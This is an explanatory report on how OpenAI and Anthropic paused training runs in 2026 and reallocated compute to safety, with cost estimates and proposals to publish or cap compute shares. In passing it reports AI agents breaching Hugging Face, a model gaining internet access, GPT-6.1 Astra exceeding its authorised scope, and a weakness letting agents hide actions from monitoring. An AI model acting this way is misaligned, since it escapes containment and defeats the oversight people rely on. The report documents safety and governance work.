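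In April 2024, OpenAI's preparedness team and leaders agreed on another way to limit the delay with GPT-4o. If the tests revealed anything alarming, the company would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested. Customers would still have received a new model on the promised date, though a less capable one. The plan depended on the testers finishing in time and on the leaders accepting an unwelcome result a few days before the launch.

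A lab can also give a model to a small group first, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6. This lets some users benefit while tests continue, and the Code lists gradual access as one way to reduce risk. However, it may not satisfy the Code if giving the model to the first customers counts as putting it on the market, because the full assessment would then have to come before the preview.

A binding rule that made every leading lab wait 20 business days would relieve the competitive pressure that the Financial Times' sources described, because no lab would fall behind the others by waiting. A voluntary code does this only for its signatories. A lab that signs and waits the full period may still see a rival launch first, so it has a reason to interpret the exceptions broadly or to count as much early preparation as it can toward the 20 days.

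There is little evidence on how much the extra days would improve safety. UK AISI found the jailbreak in GPT-5.5 after six hours, so even a short test can reveal a serious fault, but the institute didn't manage to test the repaired version. A lab could wait 20 business days without anyone running that second test. For safeguards, it might work better to require an outside evaluator to retest the final configuration before launch, however many days that takes.

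## What OpenAI and Anthropic did with runs and chips in the pauses of 2026

A lab can also make time for safety work by stopping training. OpenAI did this twice in 2026, and Anthropic postponed a run due to begin in November. Both companies gave dates for at least some of these decisions. They said much less about the chips, which cost money whether or not a run is using them.

OpenAI's pauses followed the July breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, by OpenAI's own AI agents.

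| Lab | What it held back | From | Until |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | After the July breach | Two weeks later |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Before 18 August | 28 August |
| OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 20 September | 1 October |
| OpenAI | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September | No date given |
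| Anthropic | Its riskier reinforcement learning environments | Summer | Several weeks later |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | November | January at the earliest |

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts tasks repeatedly, and training strengthens the behavior that led to success. Many of these tasks involve running code or using other tools, so OpenAI's security measures affected RL more than pretraining.

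### OpenAI's first pause

Right after the breach, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models on research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more restricted way to run code, then decided job by job what could resume. The main source for what followed is OpenAI's post of 18 August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). By then, OpenAI had paused RL for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and it still had its largest planned RL run on hold while it used smaller runs and evaluations to check the models' behaviour and its own safeguards.

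The post doesn't give the day the two weeks began. OpenAI had told Axios earlier in August that it was pausing some work (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). It wouldn't tell the Guardian when the slowdown had started or when the normal pace would return, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *OpenAI объявила о замедлении разработки ИИ после сбоя в контроле над агентами*. Mia Glaese, who leads safety at the company, said in another interview that things were still very far from normal.

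OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. *Path to Astra* (2026), posted four days later, explains that the runs OpenAI had held longest were for future versions of Astra. The first version, GPT-6 Astra, came out on 3 September. Some of its training had stopped during the two-week pause, but the longer hold was on runs for later models. That hold therefore gave GPT-6 Astra's testers no extra days, though it could have freed chips for them.

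OpenAI was also holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September. Five days later, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed, according to *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI had resumed its largest run nine days before he said this.

### Where the chips went in August

OpenAI has not published how it used the chips while the training runs were on hold. According to tbreak, the pause applied to training and did not affect service to customers, but this doesn't show whether OpenAI used any of the chips freed from training to serve customers.

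There is better evidence that the chips went to smaller experiments. Fortune (2026) reported that the number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached its highest level in mid-August since the company began tracking it. The largest run was on hold at the time. OpenAI's researchers usually want more chips than they get, so it would be surprising if they had left a big block of them idle.

However, the number of experiments doesn't show how many chips they used, because a thousand small experiments can need fewer chips than a single large one. The number may also have risen because OpenAI's researchers had begun to hand much more of their work to AI agents, which can start experiments faster than a person can. These agents need chips too. By mid-August, the median researcher was using over $600 of inference a day, and those at the 90th percentile were using more than $7,000, which OpenAI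 calculated from the prices it charges outside developers.

OpenAI gave safety work some priority. As it moved its research jobs to more secure environments, it moved safety and alignment jobs first. Axios also reported that OpenAI was increasing the compute it uses to understand how its systems reason and act. Neither source gives the amount of compute involved.

Some chips may have been idle at least part of the time. On 18 August, a "significant number" of jobs involving Astra were still on hold because OpenAI hadn't moved them. Other teams could use the chips only if their jobs already met the new security rules. OpenAI wrote that the security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", which suggests that smaller experiments didn't make up for everything it had stopped.

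### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

On 20 September, one of OpenAI's research models gained limited internet access through a configuration error, and OpenAI paused frontier training again. In this broader pause, OpenAI said it would stop "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to a September Press Trust of India report. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* cites an OpenAI statement that RL training and internal use of these models resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

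More is known about how OpenAI used its chips during this pause. It used teams of agents, powered by its models with the strongest hacking abilities, to look for weaknesses in its research environments, so some chips were doing safety work while training was paused. OpenAI must have exempted these agents from the pause, which otherwise covered tool use by its most capable models. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and ways for isolated agents to communicate. OpenAI repaired its systems before it restarted training.

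It isn't clear how much of this will last. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research organisation, reported on 22 October that their pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

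The pause also led to a lasting change in how OpenAI divides its chips. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Is Now Training Its Most Advanced Models Without The Internet* (2026), the company wrote that it had "reserved substantial compute for continuous red-teaming", meaning that its models would keep searching for ways out of their containment. The quoted statement doesn't specify how much compute, and red-teaming the containment doesn't replace tests of what a new model can do or how it behaves.

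OpenAI also wants each large run to pass a review. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier RL run before continuing it. By November, OpenAI's models needed a safety review to move from research to internal use and from there to customers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that the new requirements slow releases. They may also leave chips idle. If a run reaches a review on Friday and the reviewers decide on Wednesday, its chips go unused for five days unless someone finds other work for them.

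OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September because its researchers had raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had planned to release the model in October and that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI hasn't said whether the model came from the run it restarted in August. The halt freed the chips that would have served GPT-6.1 Astra to customers, but many of those customers presumably kept using GPT-6 Astra, which also needs chips.

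### What Mark Chen's 5–10% could mean

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, reportedly said that the company had moved 5–10% of its compute from training new models to safety work. This is the only percentage available for the shift, and it isn't clear what it is a percentage of. OpenAI's posts of 18 August and 1 September don't mention it.

The next table assumes that OpenAI has 100 units of compute and splits them evenly between R&D and customers, roughly as it did in 2025. It also assumes that final training runs take a tenth of the R&D compute, as Epoch AI estimated for 2024.

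| 5–10% of what | Total | Compute moved to safety |
|---|---|---|
| All of OpenAI's compute | 100 units | 5 to 10 units |
| R&D compute | 50 units | 2.5 to 5 units |
| Final training runs | 5 units | 0.25 to 0.5 units |

The first reading fits Chen's reported words best, but it is hard to reconcile with the 2024 figures. By those figures, final runs would use only 5 units, so OpenAI couldn't take 10 units from them even if it stopped them all. Chen may have counted the experiments that lead up to a new model as part of training it. Large runs may also take a bigger share of R&D now than in 2024.

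Monitoring could account for much of the shift. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% of "the inference compute being monitored", which includes compute for the attempts a model makes during RL. If 25 to 50 of the 100 units were monitored inference, the monitoring would need 5 to 10 units, which is all of Chen's shift under the first reading and would leave none of it for new alignment experiments.

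The length of the shift also matters. If OpenAI moved 5 units for only the two weeks of the first pause, safety work gained less than 0.2% of the company's compute for the year. If the shift is permanent, safety work gains 5%. OpenAI's 2023 promise of 20% for safety had a similar problem because the company never published a schedule.

### Anthropic's paused environments and postponed run

On 19 August, the day after OpenAI's announcement, Constantin reported that Anthropic saw no need to pause. Twelve days later, in a post called *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic disclosed that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. An RL environment is a setting in which a model is trained, such as a simulated office computer. A training run can continue in the other environments, so Anthropic may have paused the risky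 ones without freeing any chips.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that labs should slow the growth of AI capabilities so that work on the risks could keep up, and "make wise use of the time we gain". In a second essay on 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he announced what Anthropic itself was doing.

Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It wanted more time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. The company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, according to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*.

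He gave more detail about staff than about chips. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees, mostly from RL, pretraining and inference, to alignment, security and monitoring, and it was now moving more than 100 others. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company had also set up highly restricted clusters for training and running its most sensitive models. Reassigned engineers can work on safety for six weeks without the thousands of chips a pretraining run would have used.

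Smaller research projects continued and could have used some of those chips, and customers could have used others. Demand for Anthropic's models exceeded its compute, and the company released two new models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November, the month pretraining was supposed to begin. Some chips may also have been out of use while engineers built the restricted clusters. These possibilities are inferences, since the accounts of Amodei's essay don't specify how many chips the run would have used or who has them now.

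### What the IPO filing adds

Anthropic had already disclosed a delay to investors in its IPO prospectus, filed on 26 October. It wrote that it had "recently" decided to delay pretraining of a new frontier base model "for more than a month" to protect its weights better. techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, treats this as the delay that Amodei announced in November. If so, Anthropic decided on it at least five weeks before most people heard of it.

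Anthropic made the disclosure in its risk factors, the section where a company has to warn investors about what could go wrong. It wrote that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue. The passages the blog quotes don't give the cost of the delay or connect it to a number of chips.

Anthropic can't easily avoid that cost because it owes Google and Amazon minimum payments, and it can't get a refund by returning the chips for six weeks.

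The blog also points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day when pretraining starts. It still argues that Anthropic did move something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The filing makes it likely that the delay is real, but an outsider can't tell whether a late cluster or a late experiment would have held up the run anyway.

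### The cost of holding a run

OpenAI built GPT-6 Astra on its largest training run so far, which used more than 100,000 GPUs, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). If a lab paused a run on 100,000 chips, it would free 2.4 million chip-hours a day for other uses. The next table values each chip-hour at $1.50 to $3, the prices Epoch AI used for H100s.

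| Length of the hold | Chip-hours | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 2.4 million | $3.6 million to $7.2 million |
| 14 days | 33.6 million | $50 million to $101 million |
| 42 days | 100.8 million | $151 million to $302 million |

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published the size of the runs it held, and newer chips probably cost more per hour. The lab also pays these sums whether or not it holds the run. What it loses is the difference between the run and whatever the chips do instead. If other jobs use 80% of the chips, and their work is worth half as much per chip-hour as the run, the lab loses

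1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 60%

of the value. Over 14 days, that would be between $30 million and $60 million.

The loss could be much smaller for a lab that lacks the chips to serve all its customers. Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter, or about $54 million a day. If the chips from a postponed run suited its customers' requests, Anthropic could have used them in place of some of those expensive rentals. That might have lowered its bills for a few weeks, but the delay would also have postponed revenue from the next model.

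Restarting a paused run also disrupts other teams' work. In the invented lab with 10,000 chips, managers pause a run on 8,000 of them for 14 days and lend those chips to small experiments. The experimenters plan around the extra chips, then lose them on the day of the restart. Some chips sit idle while managers clear the cluster, as happens before any large run.

The next large run may be late as well, because it needs the same chips. If the hold lasts *P* days and the lab has planned *g* free days before each later run, the *n*th run after the held one starts late by

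max(0, *P* − *n* × *g*)

days. With a hold of 14 days and gaps of five, the next run starts nine days late, the one after it four days late, and the third on time. A lab that schedules its runs back to back has no gaps, so every later run starts 14 days late until managers shorten or cancel one. Keeping chips busy therefore makes a pause more expensive.

New safeguards can delay training by more than the pause that introduced them. If monitored inference makes up 70% of an RL run's compute, OpenAI's 20% monitoring overhead adds 14% to the total. On the same number of chips, a 60-day run would then take 68.4 days. Over two such runs, monitoring would add nearly 17 days, more than the two-week pause.

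The biggest loss from a pause may be a lab's lead over competitors. Amodei called six weeks substantial because the leading US labs are often only a few months apart. In October, he had written that Anthropic held its Mythos model back from February to June and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the day the new delay became news, but index funds had to buy the shares that day for unrelated reasons, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors viewed the delay.

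### Whether testers gained time

A pause can leave safety testers with more days, fewer days or the same number. In the invented lab from the first section, training ends on day 60, the launch is on day 90, and a team with 100 chips needs 20 days for its tests. The lab then decides to pause for 14 days.

| What the lab pauses | Launch | Days between training and launch | Do the tests fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
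| Nothing | Day 90 | 30 | Yes |
| The training run | Day 90 | 16 | No, they are four days short |
| The training run | Day 104 | 30 | Yes, with no time gained |
| The release of the finished model | Day 104 | 44 | Yes, with 14 more days |

A pause in training affects safety testers like any other delay to the run. They get more days for testing only if the lab waits after the model is ready to test.

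The team can get around this by testing the latest saved version of the model while training is on hold. In 14 days, its 100 chips would complete 33,600 of the 48,000 chip-hours, and the other 14,400 would take six days after training ends. The tests would then fit even with a launch on day 90, as long as the team doesn't have to repeat too many of them on the finished model.

OpenAI's testers had less time to do this than the length of the pauses suggests, because the security work delayed testing too. In early August, members of OpenAI's technical staff said at the Black Hat security conference that the company was slowing testing while it improved its security, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Some of Astra's evaluations were waiting for a secure environment. The September pause covered evaluation as well, and Anthropic had halted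 external cyber evaluations in the summer. If a lab pauses because its test environment is unsafe, it has to stop testing as well as training.

The August pause changed the order of the queue because OpenAI moved safety jobs to the new environments before other research. Safety teams could therefore resume work while other teams waited. Normally, a large training run would have gone first. The advantage lasted only until the other jobs had moved.

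Testing also became slower in one respect, because OpenAI now requires monitoring for every evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. If this adds 20% to the invented team's tests, the tests need 57,600 chip-hours, and 100 chips take 24 days instead of 20. Staff also have to pause a training run or evaluation immediately if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, according to Forlini (2026). Without a larger quota, these safeguards make it more likely that a test won't be finished by the launch.

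GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of extra time for safety testing. OpenAI gave up the model's planned October release because of what it found in testing. On a smaller scale, Anthropic delayed the full internal deployment of an advanced model to allow more testing and better monitoring, according to UA.News' *Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks*, which cites the Anadolu news agency. Anthropic also postponed the general release of some models.

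Anthropic's six-week delay works differently, because a model that hasn't started training can't be tested. The company can use the weeks to build better tests and safer training environments, which may save time later. But the delay lengthens the next model's test window only if the launch moves back by more than six weeks, and Anthropic hasn't announced a launch date. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi notes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it hurts the company and sometimes doesn't, so its record alone isn't enough to predict how it will use the time.

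The other measure in Amodei's essay comes closer to a guaranteed test window. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research that aims to make future models more capable. It may use the model for safety, security and alignment research from the first day. Amodei calls this an experiment and wants a law requiring 60 to 90 days at first.

Fourteen days contain ten working days, half of the 20 in the EU Code's example. The invented team with 100 chips would complete 70% of its tests in that time and would need 143 chips to finish them all. The rule could free the extra chips, because the researchers who have to wait can't run their jobs on the new model, but their chips stay busy if they carry on with an older one. The rule as reported reserves the model for safety work, but not any chips. Anthropic also decides which work counts as safety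 research, so a team that wanted to start early would have a reason to describe its project that way.

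## Proposals to publish and limit the shares of compute

By September 2026, Anthropic had decided which work to count as safety research so that it could estimate how much compute that work receives. Between 13 and 20 July, about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development went to safety work, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* The share was about 12% of the compute used by AI-driven research. Researchers outside the labs now want every leading lab to publish such figures regularly, and some want to limit how much compute a lab may use to make its models more capable.

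### What Anthropic's two percentages measure

The figures come from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which also covers how much of the company's research its AI carries out and how closely the company oversees its AI agents. Anthropic tracks compute partly because it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

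The 6% is a share of R&D compute, which excludes the chips that serve customers. In the first half of 2026, about two thirds of Anthropic's spending on compute went to training, research and internal use. If its chips were divided the same way that week, safety work used about 4% of all its compute.

The 12% is a share of a smaller total, the R&D compute used for AI-driven research. The next table shows how both percentages can be true, using an example of 1,000 R&D chips, 300 of them used for AI-driven research.

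| Kind of R&D | Chips | Chips on safety work | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-driven | 300 | 36 | 12% |
| All other | 700 | 24 | 3.4% |
| Total | 1,000 | 60 | 6% |

The figure of 300 chips is invented, but the real number can't be much above 500, because 12% of 500 is 60, the total number of safety chips. Safety work takes a smaller share of the other R&D, possibly because the other R&D includes the largest training runs.

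Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) lists alignment, evaluations and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) among the safety work. The 6% figure combines all of these, so it doesn't show how much compute went to testing a model before its release.

Some work makes a model both safer and more useful, such as a training method that helps it follow instructions. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that Anthropic counted compute that advanced both aims equally as capability work. This makes the safety figure conservative and makes it harder to accuse the company of passing off product development as safety research. If, for example, another 10% of R&D compute served both aims equally, counting half of it as safety would raise the safety share from 6% to 11%.

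One week's figure is weak evidence of how Anthropic treats safety over a year. If a training run on 400 of the 1,000 R&D chips ended and managers gave those chips to customers, safety's 60 chips would rise from 6% to 10% of R&D compute, although the safety teams would have gained no chips. Testing also comes in bursts. UK AISI's results on Claude Opus 5 appeared in July, so Anthropic's own testers may have been unusually busy that month. Anthropic also made the estimate itself, though it plans to have outside evaluators monitor such figures.

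A low share of compute doesn't necessarily mean little effort on safety. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic notes that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on compute, and that labs have no standard method for measuring such shares. The 6% is therefore not directly comparable with OpenAI's promise of 20%, which concerned a fixed stock of compute.

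The figures will become more useful if Anthropic publishes updates, because a single value can't show a trend. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposed ways to track, among other things, whether automated research speeds up capabilities more than safety. If the 12% figure fell while AI took over more of the research, that would be a warning sign.

### A record of every chip-hour

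*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how a lab could calculate the share of its total compute used for each purpose. The lab would log every job, convert usage on different chips into one unit, sort the jobs by purpose, estimate how many chips were idle, and publish the result for an outside auditor to check.

Each entry in the log gives the type of chip, the chip-hours and the period of use. The other details depend on the job.

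| Type of job | What else the lab records |
|---|---|
| R&D | Its owner, code and data, and links to any jobs or AI agents it started |
| Serving customers | The customer's account, the model, the amount of text, and whether the text feeds into training |
| Internal use of models | The same details, with links to any research jobs that the model launched |
| Monitoring | The owner, the model, the amount of text, and the jobs under watch |

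The links matter because AI agents now start many jobs themselves. If an agent launches 50 experiments overnight, the log shows which research project they belong to. The lab would also keep transcripts of what its models read and write, except where it has agreed not to store a customer's data.

The lab must convert hours on different chips into one unit, such as H100 equivalents, before adding them up. The conversion rate affects the published shares. A hypothetical lab uses 1,000 GB200s for capability research and 1,000 Trainium2 chips to serve customers, all of them day and night. The next table uses the specifications that Ontiveros and colleagues gave for the two chips.

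| Basis of comparison | Trainium2 chips per GB200 | Capability research's share of compute |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1 | 50% |
| Memory speed | 2.76 | 73% |
| Arithmetic speed | 3.75 | 79% |

The right basis for converting between chip types depends on the job. Dean and Larsen propose that labs publish their conversion rates. Outsiders could then redo the calculation with other rates if the lab also published the hours for each type of chip. If a lab changed its rates, it would have to recalculate its earlier figures, because otherwise the reported shares would change even if the lab hadn't moved any jobs.

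AI systems and people would then sort the jobs. Dean and Larsen count work as capability research if it makes models more capable at all, even if it also makes them safer. Their definition is stricter than Anthropic's, under which a project that mostly improves safety but makes the model slightly more capable could count as safety work.

Idle compute includes spare chips, chips under repair and new racks that haven't started work. In Dean and Larsen's example, it makes up 7% of the total. If the lab left idle compute out of the total, capability research's share would rise from 64% to 69%.

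The lab might publish its shares every two weeks, with an estimate of the error. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects from the category of R&D that doesn't improve capabilities, picked at random so that projects with more compute have a higher chance of selection. If a tenth of the compute in that category really belonged to capability research, the chance that at least one such project appeared among the 30 would be

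1 − 0.9<sup>30</sup> ≈ 96%

If only 2% belonged there, the chance would be 45%. A reader would still have to recognise the mistake from a short description.

To discourage false reports, Dean and Larsen recommend that labs first publish the figures in the safety frameworks they write under SB 53, a California law on frontier AI. They recommend that labs later include the figures in financial disclosures or report them under a regulation with strong penalties. They expect executives who faced liability to check the numbers more carefully themselves.

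### From a report to a limit

In Dean and Larsen's example of a lab that isn't slowing down, capability research takes 64% of compute, customers 19%, and other research 4%. Another 2% serves customers but also produces text for training. Dean and Larsen seem to add this 2% to capability research when they compare this lab with one that is slowing down, since they give the share there as 66%.

| Use | No slowdown | Slowdown |
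|---|---|---|
| Capability research, including customer use that feeds training | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Everything else | 15% | 29% |

The last row is the share left after subtracting the other two rows. For the lab that isn't slowing down, it consists of other research, idle chips and the programs that check for misuse. In the slowdown, capability research loses 46 percentage points and customers get 32 of them. That leaves at most 14 for safety research, so the plan would mainly move chips from capability research to customers.

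Dean and Larsen think labs could game the basic method, and they propose stronger audits that they believe would limit the error to about 6% even if a lab had strong reasons to cheat. If they mean 6% of all compute, the error is small compared with a fall from 66% to 20%, but larger than the 4% for other research. Auditors could then confirm a big slowdown and still miss a doubling of safety research.

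Even an honest lab would find some jobs hard to classify. A test of whether a model can break into computers shows both how dangerous the model is and which hacking skills it lacks. If the training team uses the results to improve the model, the test could count as capability research under the strict definition, and a limit on such research would then apply to a safety test.

Dean and Larsen reply that the exact boundary matters little, as long as a lab can't use compute from the other categories to make its models much more capable. This answer works well if the aim is to slow capability research, but less well if the aim is to guarantee a minimum share for safety. In their example, reclassifying 4 percentage points of capability research as other research would lower the capability share only from 64% to 60%, but would double the share for other research from 4% to 8%. A safety minimum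 therefore needs a more precise definition than a capability limit.

One option in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* is a temporary pause in which companies might have to use all their compute to run existing models. The Effective Altruism Forum post *how should you slow down ai progress if it becomes necessary* recommends a hard cap on a company's total R&D compute. If that total included safety research, safety teams would compete with training teams for a smaller pool.

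The Institute for Progress, a think tank, would have governments act only if automated AI research crossed a threshold for severe risk. Governments would then give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to customers. The institute isn't certain that the benefits of slowing down would outweigh the costs. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, says that any measure should slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speed it up.

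A rule could also require labs to use at least 25% of their compute for safety. As with OpenAI's promise, the amount depends on whether the percentage applies to all compute or only to R&D compute. In Dean and Larsen's example, 25% of R&D compute would be 17% of all compute. Either minimum would be far above the 4% of all compute that safety research could have now.

Limits on shares have another weakness, because labs keep adding chips. Cutting capability research from 66% to 20% divides its compute by 3.3. If the lab's total compute doubles every six months, capability research is back to its old amount after

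6 × log<sub>2</sub>(66 / 20) ≈ 10 months

Without the limit, the lab would have had 3.3 times as much by then, so the limit would still be slowing its progress. But regulators who wanted a lasting reduction would have to limit the amount of compute as well as the share.

Researchers also learn to get more from each chip. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, said these efficiency gains seem to be a very large part of the acceleration in AI research. thezvi quotes the comment in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, which discusses OpenAI's alternative of measuring how well a pretrained model predicts text. That measure would reflect efficiency gains, but thezvi objects that it misses everything a model learns after pretraining. Regulators could use both measures, since neither covers all of development.

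### Who gives up chips for safety

If a lab gives safety a larger share of its compute, the share for another use has to shrink. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to compare taking the compute from customers with taking it from capability research.

At the start, the lab uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety and 45% for customers. Over 18 months, its AI progresses from automating programmers' work to outperforming the top human experts. At any point in this period, people might permanently lose control of AI. Safety research builds up knowledge that lowers this danger from then on, so knowledge gained early protects people for longer. A regulator wants to minimize the danger while limiting how much service customers lose and how long each advance in capability is delayed.

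Taking the chips from capability research delays every later capability advance, while taking them from customers leaves the original dates unchanged. The delay is less than proportional to the lost compute because Gan assumes that research speed grows only with the square root of compute and that the lab's total compute doubles every six months. Under these assumptions, a lab that halves its research share finishes after 22.1 months instead of 18.

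Slower research gives safety researchers more time to learn before each more powerful model arrives, but it also exposes people to each dangerous model for longer. Under Gan's main assumptions, the extra learning outweighs the longer exposure, and moving a unit of compute from research to safety reduces the danger 25% more than moving the same amount from customers to safety. If safety research were only a tenth as productive as Gan assumes, the longer exposure would matter more, and taking compute from research would reduce the danger less than taking it from customers.

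Customers lose something either way. If research gives up the chips, customers keep their current service but wait longer for better models. They also wait longer for the end of the 18-month race, when the lab no longer needs its research chips and may be able to use them for customers. Capability research is the cheaper source if

*R*<sub>r</sub> / *C*<sub>r</sub> > *R*<sub>c</sub> / *C*<sub>c</sub>

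where *R* is the reduction in danger, *C* is the service that customers lose, and the letters r and c stand for research and customers. The next table compares two extreme cases after safety's share has already risen to 14.8% at customers' expense.

| Can the freed research chips serve customers afterwards? | Customers' later share of compute | Reduction per unit of lost service, chips from customers | Reduction per unit of lost service, chips from research | Cheaper source |
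|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, all of them | 95% | 0.084 | 0.062 | Customers |
| No, none of them | 45% | 0.084 | 0.111 | Capability research |

The two sources are equally good if customers can eventually use 63.5% of the lab's compute. Which is better therefore depends on whether chips the lab bought for training can also serve customers. Anthropic treats its compute as one shared pool, but Gan points out that the company also warns investors that some of its infrastructure might not suit its future needs.

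### What the model's percentages mean

In Gan's main example, customers lose 11.5% of the service they would otherwise have received during the 18 months, or about two months' worth. If the lab gives safety a constant 14.8% of its compute, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%. If it gives safety more than a third at first, then gradually reduces the share to 5%, the probability falls to 51%. A larger early share helps because safety knowledge gained earlier protects people for longer, and because customers lose less service while the models and fleet are still small.

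If the probability is 25% at the start, the same approach lowers it to 14%. The two results show the same relative effect. Gan's model adds up the danger over time into a total *H*, which gives a probability of catastrophe of

*P* = 1 − *e*<sup>−*H*</sup>

A fall from 75% to 51% reduces *H* from 1.39 to 0.71, and a fall from 25% to 14% reduces it from 0.29 to 0.15. In both cases, the policy removes just under half of the total danger.

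These percentages are outputs of a calibrated model, not estimates of the real probability of a catastrophe. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which also judged that stricter safety rules would lower the probability to 40%. Gan interprets this reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause at the beginning, and sets the productivity of safety research to match. The calculation therefore assumes that safety researchers can achieve a great deal with extra time. The main version also assumes that the danger ends once the AI outperforms the top experts. The model has only one lab, which always obeys the regulator, and includes a rival only as a limit on delay.

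The choice between customers and research is sensitive to other assumptions:

- If capability research takes more than 64% of compute at the start, it is the cheaper source whatever happens to the chips afterwards, because taking a small part of a large share causes little delay.
- If customers have to give up more than about 30% of their service, taking still more from them becomes so costly that capability research is again the cheaper source.
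- Gan assumes that the value of service grows with the square root of its quantity. If the value levelled off faster, for example with the fourth root, research would be the cheaper source in both cases in the table.

Labs' research shares may fall on either side of 64%. Anthropic's accounts show that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 did not go to paying customers, which would suggest that research is the cheaper source. But Gan notes that this figure includes free users and internal use, so the research share could still be below 64%. OpenAI's roughly even split in 2025 would suggest that customers are the cheaper source, as long as customers can later use the freed chips.

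If a lab gave safety a constant 25% of its compute and took all the extra from customers, the customers' share would fall from 45% to 25%. By Gan's formula, customers would lose about a quarter of their service during the 18 months, more than twice as much as in the main example.

Some customers' losses would be larger than such averages. Under one of Gan's best rules, the lab cuts customers' share of compute from 45% to 24% for the early part of the period, then restores it. The model treats service at different dates as interchangeable after discounting, but a hospital that loses access in March can't make up for it with extra capacity the following year.

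The obvious answer is to take the chips from research, as Dean and Larsen do in their example. If the chips suit customers' requests, customers there receive 51% of compute instead of 19%, about 2.7 times as much. Anthropic says demand exceeds its compute, so customers would probably use much of the extra compute. But they would wait longer for better models, which is a real disadvantage if those models would have helped them find new drugs or fix software faults.

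### Whether a safety share gives testers time

Gan's model represents safety research as a growing stock of knowledge. It has no launch dates and no tests that must finish before a release, so it can't show whether a larger share of compute for safety would give testers more time.

In the invented lab from the first section, training ends 15 days before the launch, and the tests need 48,000 chip-hours. Suppose this lab has 10,000 chips and must give at least 25% of them to safety. Managers assign 2,400 chips to long-term safety research and 100 to the evaluation team. The lab meets its 25% minimum, but the evaluation team is still 12,000 chip-hours short on launch day.

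A report covering two weeks wouldn't show the problem. The lab's chips provide 3.36 million chip-hours in that time, so the missing 12,000 are less than 0.4% of the total. The published safety share would be 25% whether or not the tests finished.

The shortage would at least be easier to fix. The evaluation team needs 134 chips, so it could borrow 34 from the safety researchers without using any chips reserved for training. With a larger safety budget, the lab could also develop better tests before the team receives the model, which would leave less to do in the last 15 days. But safety researchers have their own deadlines, and someone needs the authority to put the tests first.

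Borrowed chips help only if the tests can run on them. If the lab reports its share in H100 equivalents, it can meet the minimum with chips that the team's software doesn't support. Extra chips also don't shorten the work people have to do.

The period over which the share is calculated matters too. A lab could give safety 10% of its compute in the two weeks before a launch and 40% in the two weeks after, and still average 25% for the month, but the increase would come too late for the release tests. A minimum test period, like the 20 business days in the EU Code's example, protects testing time more directly than a compute share does, although it doesn't guarantee enough chips to use that time well.

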